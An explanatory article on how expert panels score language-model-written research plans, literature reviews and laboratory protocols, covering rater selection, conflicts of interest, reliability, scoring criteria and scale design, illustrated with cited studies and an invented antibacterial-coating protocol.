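# Expert Panels as Judges of Technical Documents Written by Language Models

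## What an expert panel is and where panels are used

An expert panel is a small group of specialists who read documents and score their quality. Journals and research funders have long used panels to judge papers and grant applications. More recently, researchers have begun using them to judge technical documents written by language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These documents include research plans, literature reviews, engineering reports and laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for a procedure).

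A computer can't mark a research plan against an answer key, as it can a multiple-choice exam, because two good scientists with the same question will write different plans. *Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a plan to evaluate a new "jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. One sound plan might assume an attacker who can inspect the model's inner workings, and another an attacker who can't. The two might also use different datasets and measures of success. Marking one plan against the other would penalize reasonable choices.

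The most direct test of a research plan would be to carry it out and look at the results. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) call this the ideal in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, but consider it infeasible for open-ended questions that no computer simulation can settle. They also point out that researchers can often find the faults in a plan before anyone runs it. Expert panels depend on this ability, which supervisors also use when they review a student's proposal.

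Some evaluators have made answer keys, usually from finished research. *Large Language Models in Randomized Controlled Trials Design* compared GPT-4's trial designs with those of real trials. This works well for an age limit, which either matches or doesn't. For qualities such as safety and practicality, the study added a qualitative rating. In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026), graders compare a model's plan with the design in a published paper, but the top mark goes to a plan that exceeds the published one. The published paper is not much help in awarding that mark, since someone has to decide whether a departure from it is an improvement.

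*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) contains 52 tasks built from the records of real laboratories, with each record cut off at some point and the rest hidden. The model under test designs experiments, a simulated laboratory returns readings, and an automated judge scores the final report against what the real laboratory later found. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45.0 out of 100. An answer key is therefore possible where a laboratory has already done the work and kept good records, but no such record exists for a plan to study a question that nobody has settled.

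### What an expert can see

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had scientists assess a model's answers to questions about papers the scientists had written. One question asked how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into use. The answer read well, giving a place and a year and reporting that 8 of the 185 microphones had needed replacing. But it left out the primary test, which came first and taught the engineers most of what they learned. The expert noticed the omission and recorded an error of chronology. The model developer on the research team assessed the same example and recorded only missing detail.

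Wrong causal claims can be just as hard to spot. When asked what a diffractive optic is, the model answered that it changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. These are all real optical processes, and a general reader would probably have found the answer convincing, but one of the experts pointed out that the device works by diffraction.

Controls are comparison conditions that let scientists interpret a result. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes several kinds. A negative control shows what response to expect without the intervention, a positive control confirms that the experiment can detect an effect, and a procedural control separates the effect of the treatment from the effect of administering it. King argues that the right choice depends on the experiment's causal structure, and that nobody can determine it from the statistical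 form of the data alone.

In *Designing life science assessments in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Kwong, Magnano and colleagues, 2026), three graders marked experimental-design answers from doctoral students and from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without knowing who had written which. The model averaged 68% and the students 91%. GPT-4o often listed plausible controls without saying whether they were positive or negative, or what each was for. A grader who checked only whether the answer mentioned controls would have missed this. Newer models write much better plans but still have a related weakness. Wan and Zhu found that the most common decision error of Claude Opus 5.5 was accepting a mechanism without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives.

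### The basic terms in an invented case

Suppose that five materials engineers score four model-written protocols for testing whether a coating kills bacteria on steel. Each protocol is a *document*, each engineer is a *rater*, and the five engineers together are the panel. Each rater gives each document a *score* from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on one *criterion*, experimental design.

| Document | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D | Rater E | Average |
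|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Protocol 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Protocol 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Protocol 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |

Every rater here scores every document, which makes this a *crossed design*. Many studies assign documents differently. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), six experts from several disciplines each received five plans from their own area. This gives the plans to people who understand them, but if different people read different plans, a low score could come from a weak plan or a harsh reader.

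*Agreement* is how closely the raters' scores of the same document match. Raters A and B agree perfectly. Rater E always scores one point lower than A, so the two never give the same score, but they rank the four protocols in the same order.

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the documents, as opposed to differences between raters or chance. The protocols' averages run from 2.0 to 4.6, and most of the variation in the table lies between protocols, so reliability is fairly high. If all four protocols had been equally good, the same small disputes between raters would have made up nearly all the variation. Reliability would then have been close to zero, even though the raters agreed just as well as before. (There are several formulas for both quantities, and they can give quite different answers.)

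*Validity* is whether the scores measure the quality they are said to measure. In Protocol 3, the panel's favorite, a technician washes the surviving bacteria off the coated steel and spreads them on a plate to see how many grow. Suppose the protocol has no step to neutralize any disinfectant that washes off with them, and no control to check for it. The disinfectant could keep killing bacteria on the plate, and the coating would look excellent whether or not it had worked on the steel. A microbiologist would probably catch this. Five materials engineers might miss it and give high scores that agree closely but are all wrong, and adding five more materials engineers wouldn't help.

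Something similar happened with the scientists whom Martin-Boyle and colleagues studied. Only 1 of 10 set out to check whether the model's citations were correct. When the researchers gave them a list of error types to look for, the number who caught invented citation details rose from one to eight. The ten were reading answers about their own papers, so they weren't a panel scoring the same documents. But if most members of a panel also didn't check citations, they would agree that a document with fabricated references was fine. The model in that study, Mixtral 8x7B, is old, so we can't infer much about current systems from its error rate, but a better model wouldn't necessarily change the experts' habits.

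### What panels in health care have scored

Health care supplies much of the evidence on how panels work in practice, because studies that use panels are common there. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) is a scoping review, which maps how a field does something without grading the quality of each study. In the review, "reliability" means roughly whether people can trust a model's answers, not the statistical reliability defined above.

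The reviewers searched PubMed, Web of Science, the Cochrane Library, CINAHL and the first 300 Google Scholar results for work published from January 2016 to July 2025. They found 4,347 records, removed duplicates, screened 2,525 titles and abstracts, assessed 254 full reports and kept 64. They found 7 more by following citations, which brought the total to 71 studies. All 71 date from 2023 or later, and all but one tested ChatGPT. The reviewers excluded 105 reports that focused on choosing or optimizing a model. Some of those may also have used panels, so 71 may be an undercount.

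The studies used many different names for their criteria, which Yang and colleagues grouped under six headings. A study could score several criteria, so the counts add up to more than 71.

| Criterion | What raters looked for | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct and current facts, agreement with guidelines, sound sources | 56 |
| Relevance | An answer to the question asked, suited to the situation and usable | 38 |
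| Completeness | All the essential parts, with enough information and depth | 37 |
| Clarity | Understandable wording and logical order | 27 |
| Safety | Risk of harm or confusion, suitable warnings | 18 |
| Consistency | Stable answers to a repeated question, no internal contradictions | 13 |

Level of detail comes under completeness, and only 6 of the 71 studies scored it. That would be a serious gap in evaluating a laboratory protocol. King quotes a published instruction to incubate yeast "with shaking overnight at 30 °C", and asks whether "overnight" means 12 hours or 24, and whether the shaker should turn at 20 revolutions per minute or 400. The choice can change the state of the cells and therefore the result. Evaluators also can't assume that experts all want the same amount of detail. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, some scientists wanted full technical detail, and others found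 it verbose.

The names of criteria are also a poor guide to what raters scored. Yang and colleagues found that "usefulness" could mean relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on the study, and that five studies didn't define their criteria. Two studies of chatbot answers each used a panel of four heart and blood-vessel surgeons and five-point scales, but defined similarly named criteria differently. In *Expert evaluation of GPT-4o and Gemini responses to patient questions*, "scientific quality" meant comprehensiveness and level of detail. In *ChatGPT and Gemini in warfarin counseling*, "scientific adequacy" meant appropriateness, completeness and clinical relevance. A reader who saw only the results could easily mistake a 4 in one study for the same finding as a 4 in the other.

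Five-point scales were the most common rating scale, used in 24 studies. Another 23 used a rubric, or written scoring guide, that the researchers made for their own study, and only two relied on an established instrument alone. According to the review's tables, 22 studies had one or two raters, 25 had three to five, and 21 had six or more. The other three didn't clearly describe their raters.

Only some of this clearly applies to engineering reports or laboratory protocols, so each part has to be considered separately. Averaging five scores works the same way in any field, and an undefined label is just as ambiguous. Other parts are more doubtful. Twelve of the studies judged accuracy partly by agreement with clinical guidelines or similar standards, and a plan for an untried experiment may have nothing comparable. None of the six criteria covers experimental design, which is often the main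 question about a research plan. In 51 of the 71 studies, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty, whereas the coating protocol above needed a microbiologist as well as engineers.

### Three uses of a panel

Some panels compare systems. Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning specialists to compare plans for 100 research goals from two versions of a model, before and after extra training. Three specialists judged each pair, and they preferred the plan from the version with extra training in 70% of judgments. In *Leveraging AI Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Trial Proposals in Dermatology*, Hauptman, Copley and colleagues (2026) had six physicians score eleven research proposals, ten from different models and one from a human author. The best model averaged 3.5 out of 5 for accuracy and the worst 1.7, while every physician gave the human proposal a 5. A rater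 who scores everything one point too low does little harm to comparisons like these, as long as that rater scores all the systems.

A panel can also decide whether a document is good enough to use. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, researchers tested whether models could draft usable plain-language versions of specialists' cancer treatment recommendations, with seven medical experts among the evaluators. Judging usability requires a threshold as well as a comparison between models, and a harsh rater can matter a great deal when scores are held to a threshold. On the ten-point scale used by Goel and colleagues, an 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes, which someone could mostly follow. Their trained model comfortably beat the untrained one, but its plans averaged 7.89, just under that level, and the untrained model's averaged 7.31.

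The third use is to check an automated judge, a language model that scores documents in place of a person. Evaluators use automated judges mainly because grading by human experts is expensive. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave this reason in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, a study of whether models can write protocols for laboratory techniques relevant to biological threats. To check the judge, evaluators usually have experts score a sample of the documents, then compare the two sets of scores. In *LabCompiler* (2026), two biologists scored each response in a 30% sample, using the judge's rubric but without seeing its scores.

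These checks often show that automated judges are too generous. Huang and colleagues found that every judge they tested was too lenient. In Hauptman and colleagues' study, models scored the proposals an average of 1.9 points higher than the physicians did, and did not detect when whole sections were missing.

A check of this kind treats the experts' scores as correct, so it is only as reliable as those scores. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), three experts checked an automated evaluator on 30 pieces of research, with one expert for each piece. When the expert and the evaluator disagreed, there was no second expert to help determine which was wrong. A larger panel helps with that, but not with mistakes that all its members share. If none of the experts checks the references, an evaluator that also ignores the references will appear to agree with the panel.

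## Choosing and recruiting the experts

The mistakes a panel's members share depend on who they are. An evaluator recruits five people, but readers usually want to know what a larger group, such as microbiologists who test coatings or reviewers for a medical conference, would think of the documents. Statisticians call this larger group the *population*. The evaluator should specify it before approaching anyone, because it determines who is eligible and because it's very hard to work out afterward which population five assorted experts represent.

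### Whom the panel stands for

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, describe a system that carries out medical AI research and writes papers about it. They invited ten people with more than five years of first-author experience in AI for healthcare to judge its papers (the first author usually did most of the work). The ten rated 20 papers without knowing who or what had written them. The system had written 5, and the other 15 came from three established conferences. All 20 were about classifying diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina.

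These ten people represent researchers experienced in writing medical AI papers, roughly the people a conference would ask to review such work. They were well placed to judge the study's five criteria: novelty, coherence, coverage of experiments, clarity and reproducibility. But Wu and colleagues also write that the ratings allow a comparison of "practical utility", which would have required eye doctors to judge. In a caption, they call the raters "medical experts (PhD/postdoc)", which readers could easily take to mean physicians.

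The six experts in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, who each rated five plans in their own area, were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and early-career faculty. Four of the five fields had one expert, and industry and manufacturing had two. (The researchers also write that each plan received six ratings, but their table of novelty scores doesn't fit that. The scores are all whole numbers in the four fields with one expert, and halves appear only in the field with two.)

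The six experts as a group might represent early-career researchers, but most of them were the only one from their field and can't represent it. The study reports average novelty scores of 4.0 out of 5 for plans in AI and 3.2 for plans in chemistry and biotechnology, and suggests that models may do worse in fields with specialized requirements. That may be true, but the comparison is between one AI researcher's scores and one chemist's or biotechnologist's, and the second person may have scored more strictly.

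*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on realistic work from 44 occupations. Experts compared the models' work with a human professional's, again without labels. The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years in the occupation, and averaged 14. They also needed a history of recognition, promotion and management responsibility, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI, which ran the study, selected fewer than 10% of applicants to contribute tasks and had at least five people in each occupation.

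This vetting is much more thorough than in the other two studies, but it applies to the people who wrote the tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues brought in "additional" experts from each occupation to do the grading, and don't describe how these graders were vetted. If the graders met the same standard, they represent the successful senior professionals who typically approve a junior colleague's work before it goes out. They don't represent the average nurse or lawyer, or the client, who may care about other things.

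### What counts as expertise

Expertise is commonly defined by years of experience, publications or hands-on practice, and these definitions can select very different people. The number of experts on a panel doesn't show how much their backgrounds vary. *HARPA* (2025), a study of a system that proposes research ideas, used 12 experts. Half had three to five years of research experience, and three had ten or more. One expert had 7 citations and another had 1,256.

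Broad field labels don't help much in choosing experts either. Of the 105 experts in *Ideation Arena* (2026), who could each report several areas, 89 chose natural language processing, 69 computer vision and 49 robotics. Someone who chooses "computer vision" may still know little about the method in a particular plan. It is more informative to ask experts how well they know the topic of the document they are judging. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) did this with 58 reviewers of finished research projects. The typical reviewer had published 11 papers, but the reviewers' average familiarity with the topic under review was only 3.2 on a five-point scale.

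It is unclear whether senior people judge better than junior ones. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, gave short research pitches to 48 journal editors and editorial board members and to 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. The pitches came from 120 published management papers, and raters had to guess which of four tiers of journal had published each one. The editors averaged 36.2% accuracy and the junior researchers 31.7%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When each group voted, the majority was right 41.6% of the time for the editors and 40.8% for the junior researchers, excluding ties. Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict accuracy.

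I would not stretch this result very far.

A journal's tier is a rough proxy for the quality of an idea, and the pitches left out methods and results, where a specialist would look for faults. Still, the finding is a reason to be wary of choosing a panel by seniority alone.

Close knowledge of a subject doesn't guarantee careful checking. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited specialists to check claims in model-written research reports. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper in the area as first author. Each also proposed the questions that the reports answered and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of these contained a planted error. The specialists got only 60.8% of the tests right. Evaluators who want raters to find errors should therefore test candidates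 on this as well as read their résumés.

### Matching the expert to the criterion

People in the same field can be good at judging different things. A microbiologist who has grown bacteria on plates hundreds of times can tell whether a protocol has the right controls, but may fill in a missing step without noticing and rate a confusing protocol as clear. A technician who has to follow the protocol would stop at the missing step, and so is a better judge of clarity, though perhaps a worse judge of the controls.

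Some studies divide the review between subject experts and other reviewers. Three experts with doctorates in their fields and one ethics expert reviewed the answer keys for *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026). In GDPval, a generalist first checked that each task met the project's requirements, then someone from the relevant occupation checked that it was realistic and that a colleague could complete it.

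However, dividing a five-person panel makes its scores less precise. If three people score the controls and two score clarity, neither criterion gets five ratings. The evaluator can avoid this by recruiting people who are qualified on most of the criteria. If that isn't possible, the published results should give the number of raters for each criterion.

### Finding, vetting and paying candidates

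Each way of finding experts favors certain people. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* recruited experts by writing to people directly and by advertising on social media and at conferences, which reaches researchers who are active there. Companies often go through a vendor. OpenAI's *Contribute to real-world knowledge work*, a sign-up page for later rounds of GDPval, asks for people who have at least five years of industry experience and are "excited about contributing to the future of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). People who dislike AI are probably less likely to apply, and they might grade its work differently.

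A trial of the actual work is a good way to vet candidates. *HypER* (2025), a paper on a system that generates scientific hypotheses, hired ten medical and scientific experts through the freelancing site Upwork. It vetted candidates through several conversations and sample tasks, which included the criteria and an example hypothesis. Sample tasks show whether someone understands the job, which a list of publications can't. Researchers can also check raters' effort afterward. Gong and colleagues excluded junior raters who spent less than a minute on each pitch.

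Experts' pay varies widely. The ten NASA scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study were unpaid, as were the four reviewers of the research-integrity answer keys. Gong and colleagues offered 100 yuan (about $14), access to a research tool, or both. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues told their specialists that full pay depended on passing hidden tests. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a first review took 109 minutes and cost $86, or about $47 an hour. They based the cost on median wages and note that their experienced experts would probably cost more.

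Unpaid panels tend to attract people who are curious about the system or who know the researchers. A flat fee for each document rewards speed. Hourly pay with a few hidden checks seems best, as long as the checks cover only clear errors and no expert's pay depends on whether they liked the documents.

### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest gives a rater a reason to favor one result. The clearest cases are people who helped build the system, their close colleagues and recent co-authors, and anyone with a financial stake in the developer or a competitor. An evaluator should exclude all of them and state this rule when publishing the results.

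People who write test materials shouldn't also approve them. For *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues had 173 scientists write research tasks in the life sciences and 453 other experts review them. Liu and colleagues disclose that OpenAI developed the benchmark and tested its own models on it, but they left out the experts' names at the request of the vendor that coordinated them, so outsiders can't check for connections.

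Experts may recognize the human-written documents used for comparison, or even have written them. Wu and colleagues chose 15 published papers for their comparison, giving priority to highly cited ones, and removed the original fonts and layouts. Someone with years of experience in medical AI could still have recognized a well-known paper from its content. Before the evaluation starts, an evaluator can ask candidates whether they have written, reviewed or read any of the human documents.

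### Why five colleagues are worth less than five strangers

Researchers often recruit a *convenience sample*, which is made up of whoever is easiest to reach, such as colleagues, former co-authors or people at their own institution. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found their ten scientists through internal networks at NASA's Langley Research Center. The scientists had 10 to 45 years of experience and came from fields as different as materials science and autonomous systems, but they all worked in one place. Nine of them didn't set out to check citations, which may have been a habit of scientists in general or only of those at Langley. Recruiting each scientist from a different institution would have made it easier to tell which.

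Which fields have panels can also depend on convenience. Gong and colleagues tested their models in eight social sciences but collected human ratings only in management, where two of the researchers had the expertise to recruit qualified raters.

The loss of information from similar raters can be calculated. Call the gap between a rater's score and the score a document deserves the rater's *error*. Averaging helps because one person's error in one direction tends to cancel another's in the opposite direction. If the raters have the same training and assumptions, their errors tend to go the same way and cancel less. Suppose that all raters have errors of the same typical size, and that the correlation between any two raters' errors is ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). Then *n* raters are worth this many independent ones:

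*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the errors of five raters have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.2, the panel is equivalent to 2.8 independent raters. At ρ = 0.5, it is equivalent to 1.7. Recruiting more people of the same kind hardly helps, since even 50 raters with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to only about two independent ones. These correlations are invented, and an evaluator usually can't measure the real one, because that would require knowing the score each document deserves. The evaluator can't detect shared errors from the scores alone either, because raters who share errors also agree, so a panel of close colleagues can look better than a panel of strangers.

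### Specialists, generalists and the number of fields

Specialists are usually the right choice for judging accuracy and experimental design. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues argue that checking a claim becomes much harder even slightly outside one's area. But a narrow specialty may contain only a few dozen people, many of whom have trained or written papers together, so it is harder to find five who are independent of each other and of the system's developers. Raters from a neighboring specialty are easier to find. They can judge whether a literature review is well organized, but are less likely to notice that it has left out an important paper.

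Generalists are useful judges when the document is written for a general audience, or when the criterion is something like following instructions. They are a poor substitute for specialists in judging technical correctness, because a fluent but wrong explanation can easily convince them.

Five experts spread over five fields provide only one opinion in each. The six-expert study of research plans had almost the same problem. With a panel of five, it's generally better to choose one kind of document in one narrow field and limit the conclusion to that field. To compare fields, an evaluator needs several raters in each. HypER's ten experts included four physicians, two biomedical scientists, two pharmaceutical researchers and two public health experts. A mixture like this makes sense when every document needs several kinds of knowledge and all the raters read the same documents.

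### A specification for a panel on laboratory protocols

Suppose an evaluator wants to score 20 model-written protocols for testing whether coated steel kills bacteria. The criteria are accuracy, experimental design, level of detail and clarity. The numbers below are reasonable for this example, but other evaluators might choose different ones.

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Population | People who test antibacterial surfaces in universities, companies and commercial testing laboratories |
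| Members | Two microbiologists who design these tests, two technicians who mainly follow other people's protocols, and one coatings engineer who has also run the tests |
| Experience | At least three years of laboratory work and ten tests of this kind, including one in the past two years |
| Search | Fifteen candidates from professional societies, testing laboratories and the authors of relevant papers, with no more than two from the research team's own contacts |
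| Screening | One paid hour reviewing a protocol with three planted faults, including the lack of a step to neutralize leftover disinfectant |
| Independence | Five different institutions, and no two members with a shared supervisor, employer or paper in the past five years |
| Exclusions | Anyone who helped build the system, works with its developers, has a financial stake in them or a competitor, or wrote any of the test documents |
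| Pay | $80 an hour, whatever scores the rater gives |
| Reserves | Two more candidates who passed the screening |

All five members have run the tests, so each can score every criterion and the design stays crossed. The technicians are there mainly to judge clarity and level of detail. If they find a protocol confusing and the microbiologists don't, the evaluator should report that difference, because an average would hide it. The engineer is the most likely to know whether a coating releases disinfectant into the liquid used to wash off the bacteria.

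The evaluator should admit only candidates who find the missing neutralization step and at least one other fault. This makes the panel more careful than the population it comes from, so the published report should state how many candidates took the screening and how many passed. If only 6 of 15 passed, readers would learn that many people who do this work would have missed a serious fault.

At 45 minutes per protocol, each rater needs 15 hours. Five raters would cost $6,000, and screening 15 candidates would add $1,200. If the evaluator can't find five people who meet every requirement, the minimum years of experience should be the first requirement to relax. Gong and colleagues' results give little reason to think that seniority makes someone a better judge, whereas the screening directly tests a skill the panel needs.

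## Writing the criteria and the rating scale

The five people on the coated-steel panel still need to know what to score. If the form lists only "accuracy, 1 to 5", one rater may check the facts while another judges whether the method would work, and they could give different scores even if they notice the same faults. For each criterion, the evaluator should provide a definition, a list of things to check, and anchors, which are descriptions or sample documents that show what a score means. Anchors for 1, 3 and 5 are usually enough, since raters can use 2 and 4 for documents that fall in between.

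Each fault should also count against only one criterion. If a wrong temperature lowers the scores for accuracy, detail and design, one mistake will look like three.

### Accuracy

Accuracy means that the document's statements are true and its sources support them. Raters can't check every statement in a long report, so the evaluator should mark the ten or so that matter most, such as quantities and references, and have every rater check those. Raters should also note any other errors they find.

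For a literature review, a 1 would mean that the main conclusion rests on a study that doesn't exist or that found something else. A 3 would mean that some details are wrong, such as the number of patients in a trial, but the conclusions still hold. A 5 would mean that every statement the raters checked matches its source.

A confident tone can make a document seem more accurate than it is. "Incubate at 37 °C for 24 hours" sounds more authoritative than "incubate at about 37 °C, probably for a day", but either could be wrong for the bacterium being grown.

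Raters can also mistake coverage for accuracy. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on specialist writing such as legal case summaries and clinical notes. The models wrote something for more than 67% of the items that experts required, but the best model scored only 26.8% on a measure of how well its content matched a reference. Those models are old now, but a rater who only checks whether each topic is present would still overrate a document that covers everything and gets much of it wrong.

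Checking references takes time, so an assistant could look them up and give all the raters the results. *FundingClaw* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes grant proposals. An automated judge checked the proposals' citations, but the human reviewers were not asked to, because it would have made their work take several times as long. They were also told not to search online, so they had little chance of catching an invented reference. Under its scoring guide, the automated judge samples five important references and gives full marks if four of them exist. That seems too lenient, since even one invented reference is a serious fault.

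### Relevance

Relevance is whether the document answers the request. Raters should list what the request asks for before they start reading the document.

Suppose a hospital asks for a protocol to test whether a coating kills bacteria on dry steel, and a model writes an excellent one that keeps the steel wet. The protocol should get a 1 for relevance, because a coating that works when wet may do nothing when dry. A clumsy protocol that tests everything the hospital asked for should get a 5 for relevance and lose marks for clumsiness under other criteria. A protocol that tests dry steel but leaves out one of the bacteria the hospital named might get a 3.

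Scientists reviewing the questions in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of how well models reason about laboratory protocols, rated relevance and scientific soundness separately. A question stayed in the test only if it scored at least "Very Strong" on both, so a high score on one couldn't make up for a low score on the other.

### Level of detail

Experts rate level of detail by judging whether the intended reader could do the work without guessing. The evaluator has to specify the reader, because experts differ in how much detail they want. For the coated-steel protocols, the reader might be a technician who has tested antibacterial surfaces before, but not with this method.

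Raters should go through the steps and write down every question the technician would have to ask, ignoring any whose answer couldn't affect the result. A protocol that raises no such questions gets a 5, and one that raises two or three gets a 3. If the technician would have to design part of the test, it gets a 1.

A long document isn't necessarily detailed. A ten-page protocol can still leave out how long the bacteria should stay on the steel. Length can also be hard to separate from quality, as in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026), which compared two ways for a model to answer questions about 24 research papers. The model either searched for relevant passages or browsed a wiki it had compiled from the papers. The wiki answers averaged 740 words and the search answers 385. Automated judges also scored the wiki answers higher for organization and for connecting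 findings across papers. Cochran notes that longer answers have more room for both, and that the study can't separate this effect from a real advantage.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by giving all the models the same word limit. Publishing the word counts with the scores also helps, although a correlation between length and score wouldn't prove bias, because more detailed documents need more words.

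### Experimental design

The experimental design criterion covers whether the planned experiment could answer its question, whatever the result. This is too much to judge at once, so it helps to check six parts separately.

| Part | What to look for | Example for coated steel |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A claim that the results could contradict | The coating kills at least 99.9% of the bacteria within two hours, compared with bare steel |
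| Controls | Comparisons that rule out other explanations | Uncoated steel, and a check that leftover disinfectant doesn't stop bacteria from growing on the plate |
| Sample size | Enough independent repeats, with a reason for the number | Steel from several coating batches (ten plates from one piece of steel are not ten repeats) |
| Measurements | A method that can detect the effect | At least 10,000 bacteria at the start, if the method can't detect fewer than 10 |
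| Analysis plan | Calculations and exclusion rules chosen in advance | How to treat a plate on which nothing grows |
| Counter-result | A result that would count against the hypothesis | An average kill below 99.9%, with no option to keep extending the time until the coating passes |

A protocol should get a 1 if no result could answer the question, as with the protocol described earlier that had no step to neutralize leftover disinfectant. It should get a 3 if the experiment could answer the question but has a weakness that leaves some doubt, such as too few batches. It should get a 5 only if all six parts are sound. Raters shouldn't just count the parts, because a missing exclusion rule usually can't ruin an experiment the way a missing control can.

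The neutralization step also shows how to assign a fault to one criterion. If the step is missing, the fault is in the design. If the protocol includes the step but doesn't name the chemical, the fault is in the level of detail. If it names a chemical that doesn't neutralize this disinfectant, the fault is in accuracy.

### Two published scoring guides

SCOPE, the benchmark in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, divides the design of a machine-learning experiment into six parts and scores each from 0 to 5. The planning parts are the main experiments, ablation studies (which remove components of a method one at a time to see what each contributes) and further analyses. The configuration parts are the choice of datasets, baselines (existing methods for comparison) and metrics.

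Scoring these separately reveals differences that a total would hide. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, averaged 4.62 for further analyses but only 2.01 for datasets. All seven mainstream models did worse on configuration than on planning. Part of this gap may come from the scoring guide, though. Any suitable dataset is good enough for the planning scores. But a plan that uses none of the published paper's key datasets normally gets a 1 for datasets, even if its alternatives are reasonable. (Elsewhere the paper says that such a plan gets a 0. An evaluator should look for contradictions like this before raters start.)

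SCOPE also has a rule for fatal flaws. A plan that invents a dataset, uses a fundamentally unsuitable metric or breaks a stated constraint gets a 0 for the affected part. The other five scores stand, so a plan with an invented dataset could in principle still get 25 out of 30. Reporting the rate of fatal flaws separately, as SCOPE does, is therefore useful. The rate ranged from 0.67% to 14%, depending on the model and whether it could search the web.

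A laboratory evaluator couldn't adopt these six parts unchanged, because none of them covers sample size or what result would count against the hypothesis.

In *FundingClaw*, human reviewers scored grant proposals from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including feasibility. To get a 5 for feasibility, a proposal needed specific methods (down to the model, algorithm or formula), a complete experimental design, and a list of risks with ways to deal with them. A proposal with only "high-level slogans" got a 1. These anchors are useful because a reviewer can point to the text that justifies a score.

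But the anchors don't cover a proposal that has specific methods and a complete design but ignores the risks. The general description of a 4, "concrete but lacking depth", doesn't help much. More seriously, a detailed plan for an impossible project could get a 5, because neither anchor mentions whether the team could finish the work with the time, people and money available, which is what most people mean by feasibility.

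### Choosing a format

Separate scores are only one possible format. The table gives rough estimates of how long one rater would need for 20 protocols, not counting reading time.

| Format | Rater's time | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | Half an hour | The reasons for the score |
| Separate scores on five criteria | 3 hours | Faults that fit none of the criteria |
| Yes-or-no checklist of 30 items | 5 hours | Degrees of quality, and the importance of each item |
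| Ranking of all 20 | 2 hours | How good any protocol is, and how far apart they are |
| Choice between two, for all 190 pairs | 10 hours | How good either protocol is |

Choosing between two documents takes much less work when there are only two systems to compare. If both systems answer the same 20 requests, each rater makes 20 choices instead of 190. However, the results can't show whether either system's protocols are good enough to use.

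A checklist also takes a long time to write. Ruan and colleagues report that their checklist for legal case summaries took more than 10 hours of expert effort. A checklist can be slow to use as well. Liu and colleagues wrote one with 78 items for the automated judge, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1, but condensed it into six criteria to reduce the burden on human reviewers.

A panel can also combine formats. *VideoWeaver* (2026), a study of systems that make long videos, used yes-or-no scores to diagnose faults and human rankings to compare the systems. The researchers avoided a 0–5 scale for the diagnosis because people may disagree about where "slightly coherent" ends and "moderately coherent" begins. For a panel of five scoring technical documents, a good combination is separate scores for the main criteria, a short checklist for experimental design, and an overall score.

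### How many points the scale needs

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six models to score the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six existing tests, whose tasks included judging how similar two sentences were and how good a summary was. The study used intraclass correlations, which are close to 1 when scores match well, to measure both the reliability of the students' average score and the agreement between the students and the models.

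| Scale | Reliability of the students' average | Agreement between students and models |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but students and models agreed most on the 0–10 scale when rating the quality of chatbot answers and on the 0–100 scale when rating the similarity of sentences.

The choice of scale made little difference to the students' own reliability. Averaging 12 people's ratings hides much of their disagreement, but the figures imply reliabilities of about 0.90, 0.87 and 0.89 even for five raters. Li and colleagues also allowed fractions on every scale, so a rating on the 0–5 scale could be 3.7. The study therefore compared ranges of numbers and can't show whether five whole-number options are better than ten. Its items were also much shorter than a typical research plan.

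A five-point scale is a sensible default, mainly because it's easier to write distinct anchors for five levels than for ten. Some criteria need fewer levels. In *LabCompiler*, biologists scored repairs to faulty protocols from 0 to 2 and other qualities from 0 to 5.

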